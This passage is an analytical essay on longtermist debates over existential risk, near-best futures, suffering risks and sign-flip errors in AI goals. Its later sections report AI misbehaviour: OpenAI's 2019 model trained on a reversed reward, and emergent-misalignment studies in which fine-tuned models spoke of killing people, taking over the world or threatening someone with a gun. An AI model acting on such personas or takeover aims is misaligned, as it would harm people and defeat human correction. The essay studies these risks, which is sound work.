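The last of the three supports is that some unknown use of matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", might produce far more value than anything else. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule. If valorium exists, a civilisation that did almost anything else would be worth very little compared with one that made it. This argument doesn't depend on convergence or a limit.

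To meet their bar, the best uses of resources would have to produce, on average, over a thousand times as much value as the other positive uses people are likely to choose. Because the comparison is with likely uses, it doesn't matter that nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Nearly every possible arrangement also fails to be a working car, yet companies still make cars.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one preliminary survey, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand. The perceived strength of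 light, sound and weight also rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there are some signs that pleasure behaves similarly.

Another test is to imagine choosing between two offers. One is ten years that feel as good as the best moments of your life so far. The other is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were over a thousand times better than your best moments, the gamble would have the higher expected value. Few people would find it attractive, but that could be because they can't imagine such an experience. There was no evolutionary pressure for people to be able to feel the greatest joy a mind could feel. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given how little anyone knows.

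Using this argument to show that P(utopia) = 1 − P(doom) raises a further problem. Under a forum post called *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)*, a commenter says that a superintelligence aligned with normal human values would be a big win. The reply is that this outcome adds hardly any expected value compared with the post's idea of utopia. On such a view, a world where nearly everyone had a far better life than today could belong in the bottom cluster, next to extinction. Even if there were two clusters of value, the dividing line would then run between near-best futures and everything else, so the chance of utopia in the ordinary sense would not be 1 minus the chance of doom.

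### Divided resources

Different groups may end up controlling different parts of the future, and MacAskill and Assadi think this undermines Dichotomy even if valorium exists. Star systems may be easy to defend, because they are so far apart, so whoever settles one first might keep it indefinitely. If groups that make valorium hold 30% of all resources, and everyone else produces a thousandth as much value per unit, the future achieves

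0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 30.07%

of the possible value. Any other share would give a different result, so the value of the future could fall anywhere between almost nothing and 100%. People could also influence the share in advance, for instance by spreading better moral views before anyone settles space.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that dividing resources among a vast number of groups would bring back the two clusters. Suppose each territory independently has a 30% chance of making valorium. With ten territories, the standard deviation of the share that makes it is about 14 percentage points, so the result could easily be 10% or 50%. With 10,000 territories, the standard deviation is less than half a point. Almost every surviving future would achieve about 30% of the possible value, and avoiding extinction before the division would matter most.

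The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the territories are independent and that the 30% figure is fixed. If most territories used AIs descended from the same few models, they might succeed or fail together. And if people could raise the figure to 40% by acting before the division, nearly every surviving future would improve by a third. Dichotomy requires the clusters to stay where they are whatever people do, so having many territories would support Dichotomy only if nobody could influence what the territories had in common.

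### Uncertainty about the shape

Someone who isn't sure about any of this should not expect two clean clusters. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that futures are all-or-nothing, and a 40% chance that value is spread evenly between zero and the maximum. Then 80% of the even spread falls between a tenth and nine-tenths of the maximum, so they should give that range a probability of

0.4 × 0.8 = 32%

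Believers in Dichotomy could argue that if the best futures would be far more valuable in a world with two clusters, that possibility might dominate the expected value even if it were unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi reply that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories. They also think this argument would let the most extreme theories decide everything. Someone who gives extra weight to a theory because it makes the best uses of resources a thousand times better should give even more weight to one that makes them a hundred thousand times better, unless they find it at least a hundred times less believable.

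Another defence of Maxipok, which doesn't depend on clusters, is that perhaps only extinction has permanent effects and everything else averages out over time. MacAskill and Assadi reject this because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They add that the argument would support a rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity survives, instead of Maxipok. A civilisation of misaligned AIs would count, so this rule would give people no reason to work on alignment.

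### Reasons to expect a middle

The two-cluster picture also has critics outside Forethought. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* gives several reasons for putting weight on a broad range of outcomes between the two clusters. AI may improve gradually, so that weaker systems make the world more resilient before any system could permanently disempower humanity. Intelligence may be "jagged", with AIs far beyond people in mathematics and science but not in everything else. Trade between people and AIs may also be easier than many suppose.

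Another reason on the list is that alignment may turn out to be relatively easy, but humanity may not use it for anything as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have AI pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The future could then be pleasant but well short of near-best.

These judgements are brief and include no numbers. The point about gradual improvement is the most useful, because it implies that the shape of the distribution of outcomes depends partly on how people build AI. If one secret project went from ordinary software to superintelligence in a few weeks, its success or failure might determine the whole outcome. There would be more chances to correct mistakes if many companies improved AI over decades, and the outcome would reflect the interests of more parties.

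The lower cluster is also less uniform than it sounds, since a loss of human control could leave very different amounts of value. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding points out that a democratic government is mostly in power in its society, while even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. AIs that "dominate" the world could have as much power as either government has over its society, or much more.

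### Why keep the two clusters?

Extinction is the clearest reason to keep something like the all-or-nothing view. It doesn't come in degrees, as democracy does, and no later generation can repair it. This is true even if the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has written on existential risk, defends a weaker form of Dichotomy in his comments on the summary. He suspects that most of the things that could become permanent and lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise achievable. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and anyone following Maxipok would already try to avoid them. He accepts some exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

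The weaker claim is more plausible than Dichotomy, but the figure of 10% is an intuition. Another commenter supports it by arguing that many separate mistakes could each destroy most of the future's value. This commenter thinks that only thorough collective reflection would be likely to avoid them all. On this view, the future's value depends mainly on whether that reflection happens and what share of resources is used according to its conclusions. Whether it happens may be close to all-or-nothing, but the share of resources could be anywhere from none to all.

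Cotton-Barratt also objects to calling Maxipok false. He argues that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might follow. A single example in which it wrongly recommends a world government isn't enough to judge that. Cotton-Barratt adds that MacAskill and Assadi suggest other priorities without directly showing that people who pursued them would do better on average.

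This is a fair criticism, but Maxipok is harder to follow than it looks. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, the newsletter version of the summary, objects that the rule assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. People who think the answer is to slow AI down can claim to be following Maxipok, but so can people who would press on in the hope of solving alignment before someone worse builds a misaligned system.

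Maxipok's best practical advantage may be that rivals can agree on it. A commenter notes that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. They also worry that abandoning Maxipok would encourage "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which one group settles the future for everyone.

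Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals avoid this problem because they postpone permanent decisions. These include treaties on digital minds and space that lapse unless governments renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth. Governments could accept measures like these without agreeing on what the best future would be.

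## Is avoiding doom enough to reach utopia?

Postponing permanent decisions is worthwhile only if humanity could avoid doom and still end up with far less than it could have had. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that this could easily happen. It is part of the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), which argues for improving the futures in which humanity survives, as well as making survival more likely.

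The essay compares each future with the best feasible one, defined as a future so good that the chance of anything better is only one in ten thousand. A "mostly-great" future has at least half of that value, and a "eutopia", or "near-best" future, has at least 90%. These fractions are defined using gambles, so a guaranteed future has half the value of the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between that future and extinction.

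If, as the essay claims, common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion free and happy people, has less than half of the best feasible value, then by this definition a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Most people would presumably refuse that gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, so they have to explain why the intuition is mistaken.

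### Flaws that people may not notice

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid social ranks. The essay attributes these wrongs to people's moral beliefs rather than to a shortage of resources, and notes that even the victims often didn't see them as wrong.

The present also looks bad on many moral views. Most religions imply that the majority of humanity follows the wrong faith. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. Others point to the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases. These views conflict, but people who hold almost any of them can conclude that the world has lost much of its possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill emphasise farming, which gives tens of billions of animals miserable lives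 every year. They think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries.

AI might end poverty and disease by making everyone rich, but people would still have to decide how to treat digital minds, which might vastly outnumber humans. Neither owning these minds nor giving them full voting rights is safe on every reasonable view. If people own them, as they own software today, they may have much worse lives than they could have had. With full voting rights, they may multiply and soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if there is something especially important about human values.

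Which future is best could also depend on which theory of well-being is correct. Today, money, health and education improve people's lives whether well-being consists of pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or things like knowledge and friendship. But an advanced civilisation could build "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friends and learn nothing. A universe full of these machines might be nearly worthless if other things matter besides experience, but if only experience matters, a world of friendship and achievement would waste resources that could have gone to building them.

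People in a flawed future might not complain. If they lived happily in one solar system, they wouldn't miss the billions of others that might have been inhabited. They could even engineer their children to be satisfied with mediocre lives.

Forethought's essay argues that it is surprisingly hard to build a consistent theory of value in which any rich and free world is good enough because people can live as they choose. If value has no upper limit, a civilisation's size matters enormously. The essay estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

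An upper limit avoids this result but creates another problem if the theory scores good and bad things separately. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit on good, and bad things count in the same way. If a civilisation spread across 10²² stars, filled one star system with bad things and used the rest of its resources well, that one part in 10²² would cancel half of the achievable value.

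A theory could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, and Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that this would probably make mostly-great futures easy to reach. But on such a theory, a future in which a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled the good in some larger number of happy galaxies would be no better than extinction, and adding a single common-sense utopia would turn it into a eutopia.

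These are real difficulties for mathematical theories of value, but it's less clear that they should trouble everyone else. The essay covers only views that can rank every pair of options and that obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and many people's moral views don't meet these conditions. For example, someone might think common-sense utopia is wonderful but have no idea how to compare it with a universe full of unfamiliar minds.

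### When flaws multiply

A simple model explains how one flaw could cost so much. Suppose the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, each scored from 0 to 1. With ten factors at 80%, the value is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

so a future that does fairly well on everything achieves only about 11% of the best possible value. Nine perfect scores and one score of 10% would give almost the same result. A future with equal scores would need about 93% on every factor to achieve half of the value, and about 99% to achieve nine-tenths of it. If value were the average of the factors instead of their product, ten scores of 80% would give 80%.

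Forethought also calculates how futures would score if five independent factors were each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03. A future that is better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while the best one in a thousand score about 0.48 or more.

The assumption that the factors are independent is doubtful, because a society that reasoned well about digital minds would probably reason well about animals and population size too. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would score 1/6, or about 0.17, more than five times the average under independence. A method of building AI that improved people's moral reasoning in general could then do much more good than one that fixed a single factor.

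Whether value multiplies at all is also a matter of judgement. The essay's best analogy is a person who has everything but is severely depressed, and whose well-being may be closer to the median than to that of the happiest people. This is convincing for depression because it affects everything else in a life. It is less obvious that a world with too little diversity would lose most of the value of its happiness and freedom.

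### Comparing survival with quality

The main argument of the series is that quality has more room for improvement than survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that, if it does, the future will achieve 10% of the achievable value on average. Expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the maximum. Guaranteeing survival without improving quality would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting quality without improving survival would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Poor quality is therefore 36 times as large a problem. (The other 18 points are available only to people who solve both problems.)

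"Survival" here means avoiding any existential catastrophe, including those short of extinction. In this table, quality stays at 10%, and the ratio falls quickly as the chance of such a catastrophe rises.

| Chance of catastrophe | Points lost to poor quality | Points lost to catastrophe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5 | 0.5 | 171 |
| 20% | 72 | 2 | 36 |
| 50% | 45 | 5 | 9 |
| 80% | 18 | 8 | 2.25 |
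| 90% | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill says its argument requires only that the risk of doom this century be below 90%, but gets much weaker as that risk rises. He puts the risk at a little under 20%. Someone like Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, should see survival as the much bigger problem, even if they agree with everything in *No Easy Eutopia*.

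The 10% figure for quality matters just as much. If surviving futures achieved 50% of the possible value on average, the ratio at 80% survival would be 4, and if they achieved 80%, it would be 1. So someone who thinks common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible, and expects something like it after survival, has little reason to put quality first.

The ratio also measures only the size of the two problems, not how easily people can reduce them. If a year's work could close either 1% of the gap in survival or 0.01% of the gap in quality, the work on survival would gain 0.02 points and the work on quality about 0.007. Work on survival would then do nearly three times as much good, despite the ratio of 36. The calculation also leaves out futures worse than extinction. Including them would lower the average and could change which problem deserves more attention.

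### Convergence and bargaining

Even if few futures are near-best, humanity might reach one by aiming for it, perhaps if most people come to agree on what is good and act on it. MacAskill doubts this will happen, partly because of cases like the immortal dictator he imagined with Assadi. *No Easy Eutopia* adds that AI could make errors more convenient. For example, if companies profit from owning digital minds, they may train AI advisers to tell everyone that such minds are mere tools.

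Bargaining requires less agreement. Suppose one group wants a few planets for traditional communities, while another wants as many flourishing minds as possible across the galaxies. If each group has an even chance of taking everything, each can expect half of what it wants. If they divide the resources instead, the first group gets its planets and the second gets the rest, so both get almost everything they want.

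This works so well because one side wants something small. Two groups that both want every galaxy, for different purposes, can do little better than splitting them evenly. Some aims also conflict directly, such as filling other star systems with life and preserving them as wilderness. And groups can bargain only if they have something to offer or some power to refuse, and digital minds with no legal rights would have neither.

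Forethought treats both routes as real possibilities. But in the comment about risk, MacAskill says he ultimately argues that surviving futures achieve 10% or less of the achievable value on average. This average includes the futures in which people converge or strike good bargains, so he can't think that either route is likely to deliver a near-best future by default. A near-best future could still be within reach, because an average of 10% could mean either that nearly every surviving future achieves about 10% of the achievable value, or that one in ten is close to the best and the rest are worth almost nothing.

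### Who or what shapes the future

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares reached a similar conclusion in 2022 with a different argument. He argues that superintelligence is necessary for an amazing future but far from sufficient, and compares the possible outcomes if different kinds of minds were in charge. His best category is "strong utopia", an outcome that achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value. A "weak utopia" falls short of that but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilisations of ordinary humans.

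He first imagines that people somehow never build superintelligence or greatly enhance their own intelligence. In that case, he gives humanity only a 20% chance of keeping control of its part of the universe, aliens a 50% chance of eventually taking over, and a misaligned AI built by aliens a 30% chance of doing so. The percentages are converted from his rough odds.

| Outcome without superintelligence | If people keep control | Overall |
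|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 68% | 15% |
| Lives about as good as a fairly happy person's in 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Mediocre, with much conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
| Mediocre, with little or none | 7% | 42% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |

The chance of some kind of utopia is about 82% if people keep control but only about 18% overall. So the case for superintelligence depends heavily on aliens, and Soares's reasoning about them is very speculative. Because humanity seems to have appeared early in the universe's history, he infers that other intelligent species are probably fairly common but more than 100 million light years away. For someone who expects no aliens, the case would rest on the difference between weak and strong utopia. Soares thinks that difference is very large, since he guesses that giving up superintelligence would make the future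 orders of magnitude worse than using it well.

He is much more pessimistic about misaligned superintelligence. He expects that, by default, it would kill everyone and turn the reachable universe into something close to worthless. He expects even a randomly chosen alien civilisation to do better, because evolution might give aliens some values that people recognise, whereas current training methods probably wouldn't give AI such values. He is 90% confident that fewer than 1% of randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious, so he doesn't expect the AIs' own happiness to make up for the loss of humanity. He calls all these numbers rough and unstable.

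In Soares's best case, people solve every problem of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. A commenter pointed out that this definition practically includes a good outcome. Another described a case between success and failure, in which many groups have strongly aligned AIs but use them unwisely and fall into destructive competition. Alignment in the ordinary sense, where an AI does what its developers intend, therefore guarantees much less than Soares's best case does.

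### When everyone wants a different utopia

The forum post that ranks the chance of utopia above the chance of doom assumes total utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the greatest sum of well-being. In the post's "mediocre" outcome, a superintelligence follows ordinary human values and ten billion happy people live around every star humanity can reach. In its utopia, an AI uses every joule of energy to produce positive experiences, which the post estimates would be at least 10¹⁵ times better. If that estimate is right, a one-in-a-million chance of utopia is worth at least a billion times as much as a guarantee of the mediocre outcome.

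One commenter asked what would follow if the chance of utopia were below 10⁻²⁵. The mediocre outcome would then matter more after all. Others disliked the utopia itself, saying that a universe made entirely into happy brains sounded like a nightmare, with no hills, dogs or galaxies left to enjoy.

The most important objection was that utilitarians take advantage of other people's cooperation if they leave the work of preventing extinction to everyone else and concentrate on getting their own values into AI. If every religion and ideology did the same, there might be nobody working to prevent extinction. The commenter proposed ordinary human values as a natural point of agreement, because they include happiness along with much else. The author accepted there are reasons to compromise but thought utilitarians should still aim for their own values within those limits.

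The author conceded more to a different commenter, who imagined an AI that devoted about half of the universe to utilitarian aims, about half to some other ambitious set of values, and a few planets to ordinary human wishes. That future would be about half as good as the author's utopia by utilitarian standards. An AI with mixed values also seemed more than twice as likely as a purely utilitarian one, because developers have to satisfy colleagues, governments and the public. The author replied that the post's framework was therefore wrong, and that the expected influence of utilitarianism over an aligned AI mattered, rather than the chance that utilitarianism would control everything.

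This concession removes much of the motive for conflict, since a utilitarian can gain more by making a fair compromise likely than by trying to win outright. But it depends on compromise being possible, and a third participant thought it more likely that one agent would control nearly everything or that the agents' goals would converge. The commenter who had suggested mixed values later became less confident that an AI with them was much more likely than a purely utilitarian one.

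### Safe methods that lead to mediocre futures

A method of building AI can be very safe and still be a poor way to reach utopia. Suppose a company trained AIs to carry out any lawful task reliably and never resist correction. These AIs might never threaten anyone, but they would run factory farms as efficiently as they designed vaccines. Their owners would still decide what to use them for.

Concentrating power is a clearer example. A single, well-guarded project might have time to align its AI, with no rivals to hurry it. But if its leaders then used the AI to take permanent control, other groups could no longer bargain with them, and the future would depend on the leaders' values. Lifland estimates that futures that avoid a misaligned takeover are more likely to be great after an international slowdown than after a race.

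Fixing values early could also waste a successful alignment project. Suppose the founders of a safe AI permanently give it their own values, which score 80% on each of ten factors. The future would stay at 11% of the best possible value. If people had instead kept the AI open to correction and gradually raised each score to 95%, the future would have reached about 60%. Leaving values open is also risky, because people's values could get worse. If every score fell to 70%, the future would reach about 3%.

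Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* proposes several protections against concentrated power. Developers could make AIs follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and could limit even senior executives' access to the systems. Governments could buy military AI from several providers and have more than one branch of government oversee it. Some of these measures may conflict with safety in the narrow sense. For instance, using several providers means no single company can easily seize power, but it also means a larger number of powerful systems that could turn out to be misaligned.

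To avoid fixing values too early, Forethought suggests aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people could still reach many good futures, instead of one particular ideal. Viatopia would preserve options, encourage people to reflect on their values and organise public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. It would also have to be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn it. A project aiming for viatopia would therefore have to make some rules hard to change, such as protections for free debate, while leaving later generations free to reject its founders' idea of utopia.

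## Can aiming for utopia bring the worst outcomes closer?

If people permanently give an AI imperfect values, they may lose most of the future's potential value, but the result could still be better than extinction. Some other futures would be worse than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of a future with far more suffering than all of human history. One of its examples is trillions of digital minds doing computational work under terrible conditions, which would be a moral disaster if such minds can suffer.

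A p(doom) may not show this part of the lower tail. Two people may both put doom at 20%, but one may mean only an empty universe while the other includes a 1% chance of a universe full of misery. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures in which humans go extinct could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain, since misaligned AIs might settle space. The 1% chance of misery could matter more than the other 19%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough.

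### How a near miss could be worse than a wide one

The standard toy example of a misaligned AI is one that only wants to make paperclips. It might kill everyone, but it would have no obvious reason to fill the galaxies with people or animals. An AI built around human values would create minds deliberately, and if it got a detail wrong, those minds might have terrible lives. Brian Tomasik calls this a near miss on the website Reducing Suffering and gives two examples.

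In "SignFlip", an AI contains a perfect description of what people value, but an error reverses the sign of its goal. It then fills the galaxies with whatever people most want to avoid. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates minds with severe depression or anxiety. The suffering would be much less concentrated than in SignFlip, because the AI wouldn't be trying to cause it.

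Small errors of this kind do happen. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a suspicious email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". Hackers then got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of pure gibberish would have done no harm.

SignFlip is the shared-variance claim in its purest form. Suppose an AI captures a share k of everything people value, so that success is worth k, and extinction is worth zero. Suppose also that the worst possible future is h times as bad as the best is good, so that a reversed sign leads to −hk. If the chance of a reversal is p, then

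expected value = k × (1 − p − hp)

A more accurate description of human values raises k, which makes success better and failure worse. With p at 1%, greater accuracy improves the expected outcome if h is below 99 and worsens it if h is above 99.

Tomasik does a similar calculation for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI with values that oppose suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while SignFlip would produce all the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI those values would therefore do more harm than good if the chance of SignFlip were above one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, but is unsure whether people should try to build concern for suffering into an AI.

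The effect of alignment research also becomes harder to predict. The risk of a near miss is close to zero with no research, because nobody has pointed the AI towards human values, and zero with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether humanity has passed the peak. If it hasn't, more research makes a near miss more likely, although it may also make a very good future more likely.

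### Separating the best outcomes from the worst

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes designing AI so that small errors can't turn the best outcomes into the worst. A hyperexistential risk is a risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

Let V be a complete and correct description of what people value. An AI that maximises V differs by a single sign from one that maximises −V, so installing V would be dangerous unless developers were certain that the AI would pursue it properly. V would also expose the AI to extortion, because anyone who wanted something from it could threaten to bring about the future that V ranks lowest, and such threats make that future more likely.

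Developers could try to protect against a flipped sign with a decoy. They would give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W treats some harmless thing, such as a piece of paper with a certain code on it, as the worst thing in the universe. If the sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with pieces of paper instead of torturing people. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the AI could work out that nobody would have a reason to make such papers if W didn't include them, and would therefore leave W out of its next version. Developers could instead base W on an event that would happen at least once anyway, and give W so little weight that the AI made only a small effort to prevent the event.

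Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid every side effect that its operators had not approved, so it would not need a description of the worst futures to avoid them. Reversing its goal might still kill everyone, but the AI would lack the information to find anything worse. An AI that learned all human values would not have this protection, because information about what people most want also identifies what they most dread. People training an AI on labelled examples could reduce the problem by giving death and fates worse than death the same label.

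Separation would do little to prevent extinction. Yudkowsky thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close in design to one that would destroy it, so developers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. Far fewer designs seem to lead to fates worse than death, since most simple goals would only kill people, so developers can stay far away from those designs. If this is right, good design could break the link between utopia and fates worse than death, but utopia and extinction would still have a common cause.

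### Limited tasks or humanity's whole good?

Aguirre's tools are limited because they lack autonomy, breadth or skill, but even a superintelligence could be limited by having narrow goals. It might design a vaccine when asked and leave people to decide what kind of society to build. If they chose badly, they could give it a different task the next day. An AI responsible for humanity's overall good could act without waiting for people to agree, and if they never agree, that might be the only way to reach a near-best future.

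Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose the all-embracing goal offers a 50% chance of utopia and a 1% chance of vast suffering, while limited tasks offer 40% and 0.01%. If utopia is worth 1, vast suffering −h and everything else zero, limited tasks are better when

0.40 − 0.0001h > 0.50 − 0.01h

which is true when h is above about 10. Someone who thinks that a universe of torment is thousands of times as bad as utopia is good will find this an easy choice. Someone who thinks the two are about equally extreme will prefer the all-embracing goal.

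Giving an AI only limited tasks doesn't remove the danger from whoever sets them. An obedient AI, like the subordinate models that Del Pinal and colleagues trained, may help people do harm. Leaving out the dangerous information also looks much harder now than in 2017, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which describes in detail what people love and fear.

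### A reversed sign at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a case very like SignFlip. OpenAI researchers were training a language model from people's ratings when a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the training favoured text that people would rate badly. The model kept writing fluently, instead of producing the gibberish that would usually result, because the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty connected with keeping the text close to natural language. The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only that, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished.

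The model wrote what people had said they least wanted because their ratings had identified it, whereas a model with a random goal would have written nonsense. If the raters had given all bad text the same score, as Yudkowsky suggests doing with death and anything worse, the reversed training would have been less likely to single out the worst kind. The incident shows that such errors can happen, but it is weak evidence of how likely they would be in a project that took precautions against them. As a precaution, the paper suggests letting any rater halt a training run, much as Toyota workers can pull a cord to stop the production line when something goes wrong.

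### Emergent misalignment

More recent experiments produced broad misbehaviour without reversing any sign. They used fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe the examples as 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and talked about killing people or taking over the world. A comparison model trained on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

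*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports an original rate of misaligned answers of 20% on eight questions that Betley's group chose because they had shown interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the group had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a fairer measure of how far the damage spread.

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, got the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

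Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related patterns in four openly available models. Adjusting single patterns made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the patterns' likely origins and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

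This is the closest thing in current systems to Yudkowsky's V and −V. A model that learns from human writing how good people behave also learns how villains behave, and a small internal change can shift it from one to the other. But a chatbot that talks like a villain isn't working out the worst possible future and trying to bring it about, so the results are only weak evidence about SignFlip.

The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both very large. They asked one of these to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote "end the friendship", and after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, which fits the near-miss argument, although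 they may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Misalignment also tended to appear late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the progress on the coding task.

The exact misalignment rates are uncertain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI model acted as judge and what threshold they used to count an answer as misaligned. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and still got rates of about 4.5% to 5.9%, so part of the effect may come from unusual fine-tuning in general. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after narrow fine-tuning on medicine,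 finance and sports.

A more hopeful reading of these experiments is that if bad behaviours go together, good ones may too, so training a model to behave well in one respect might improve it in many. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a small reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the "goodness" inside a model is real goodness, since it might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus. A superintelligence that pushed hard in an almost-good direction would itself be a near miss.

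### Would near misses be rare or correctable?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a failed attempt to come very close to human values. Another page on the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, describes an AI with every human value except a preference for novelty, which repeats the same "best" day forever. They find this implausible, because engineers who could get everything else right could almost surely keep the AI from acting until they had finished. In their cruder examples, an AI that cared slightly about people might alter them to suit its own tastes, or satisfy their wishes for revenge along with their wishes for love. Many of these futures would be grim but not clearly worse than extinction.

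Ordinary engineering can also make sign errors less likely. Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, mentions computer memory that corrects its own errors and having independent teams each specify the AI's goal. If two teams each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a certain mistake, the chance that both would make it is one in a million. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which they may not be, since the bug at OpenAI reversed two signs at once.

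Tomasik even questions whether an AI indifferent to minds would create few of them. An AI built to make paperclips might simulate huge numbers of animals or people for research, with no inhibitions about causing them pain. An AI with slightly wrong human values might at least know to avoid the worst agony.

If people still controlled the AI, they could probably recognise a near miss and fix it. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, therefore suggests that the danger is greatest when an AI's goals resemble human values but people can no longer correct it. The real cases were fixable because people were still in charge. OpenAI's researchers could repair their code, and Wang and colleagues reversed the effects of training on insecure code with about 200 good examples. This is a reason to make AI reliably correctable before giving it ambitious goals.

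### Would human control be better?

People might keep control of AI and still cause suffering on a vast scale, through cruelty, indifference or competition. Vinding makes this point in *Thoughts on AI pause* against the common view that losing control is bad and keeping it is good.

Tomasik has tried to compare the two cases using numbers that he says are made up. Negative numbers stand for suffering, in arbitrary units.

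| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Digital workers and subprocesses | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would think crazy | −10 | |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with access to computing power | | −15 |
| Wild nature, real and simulated | | −3.2 |
| Ways to expand the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
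| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

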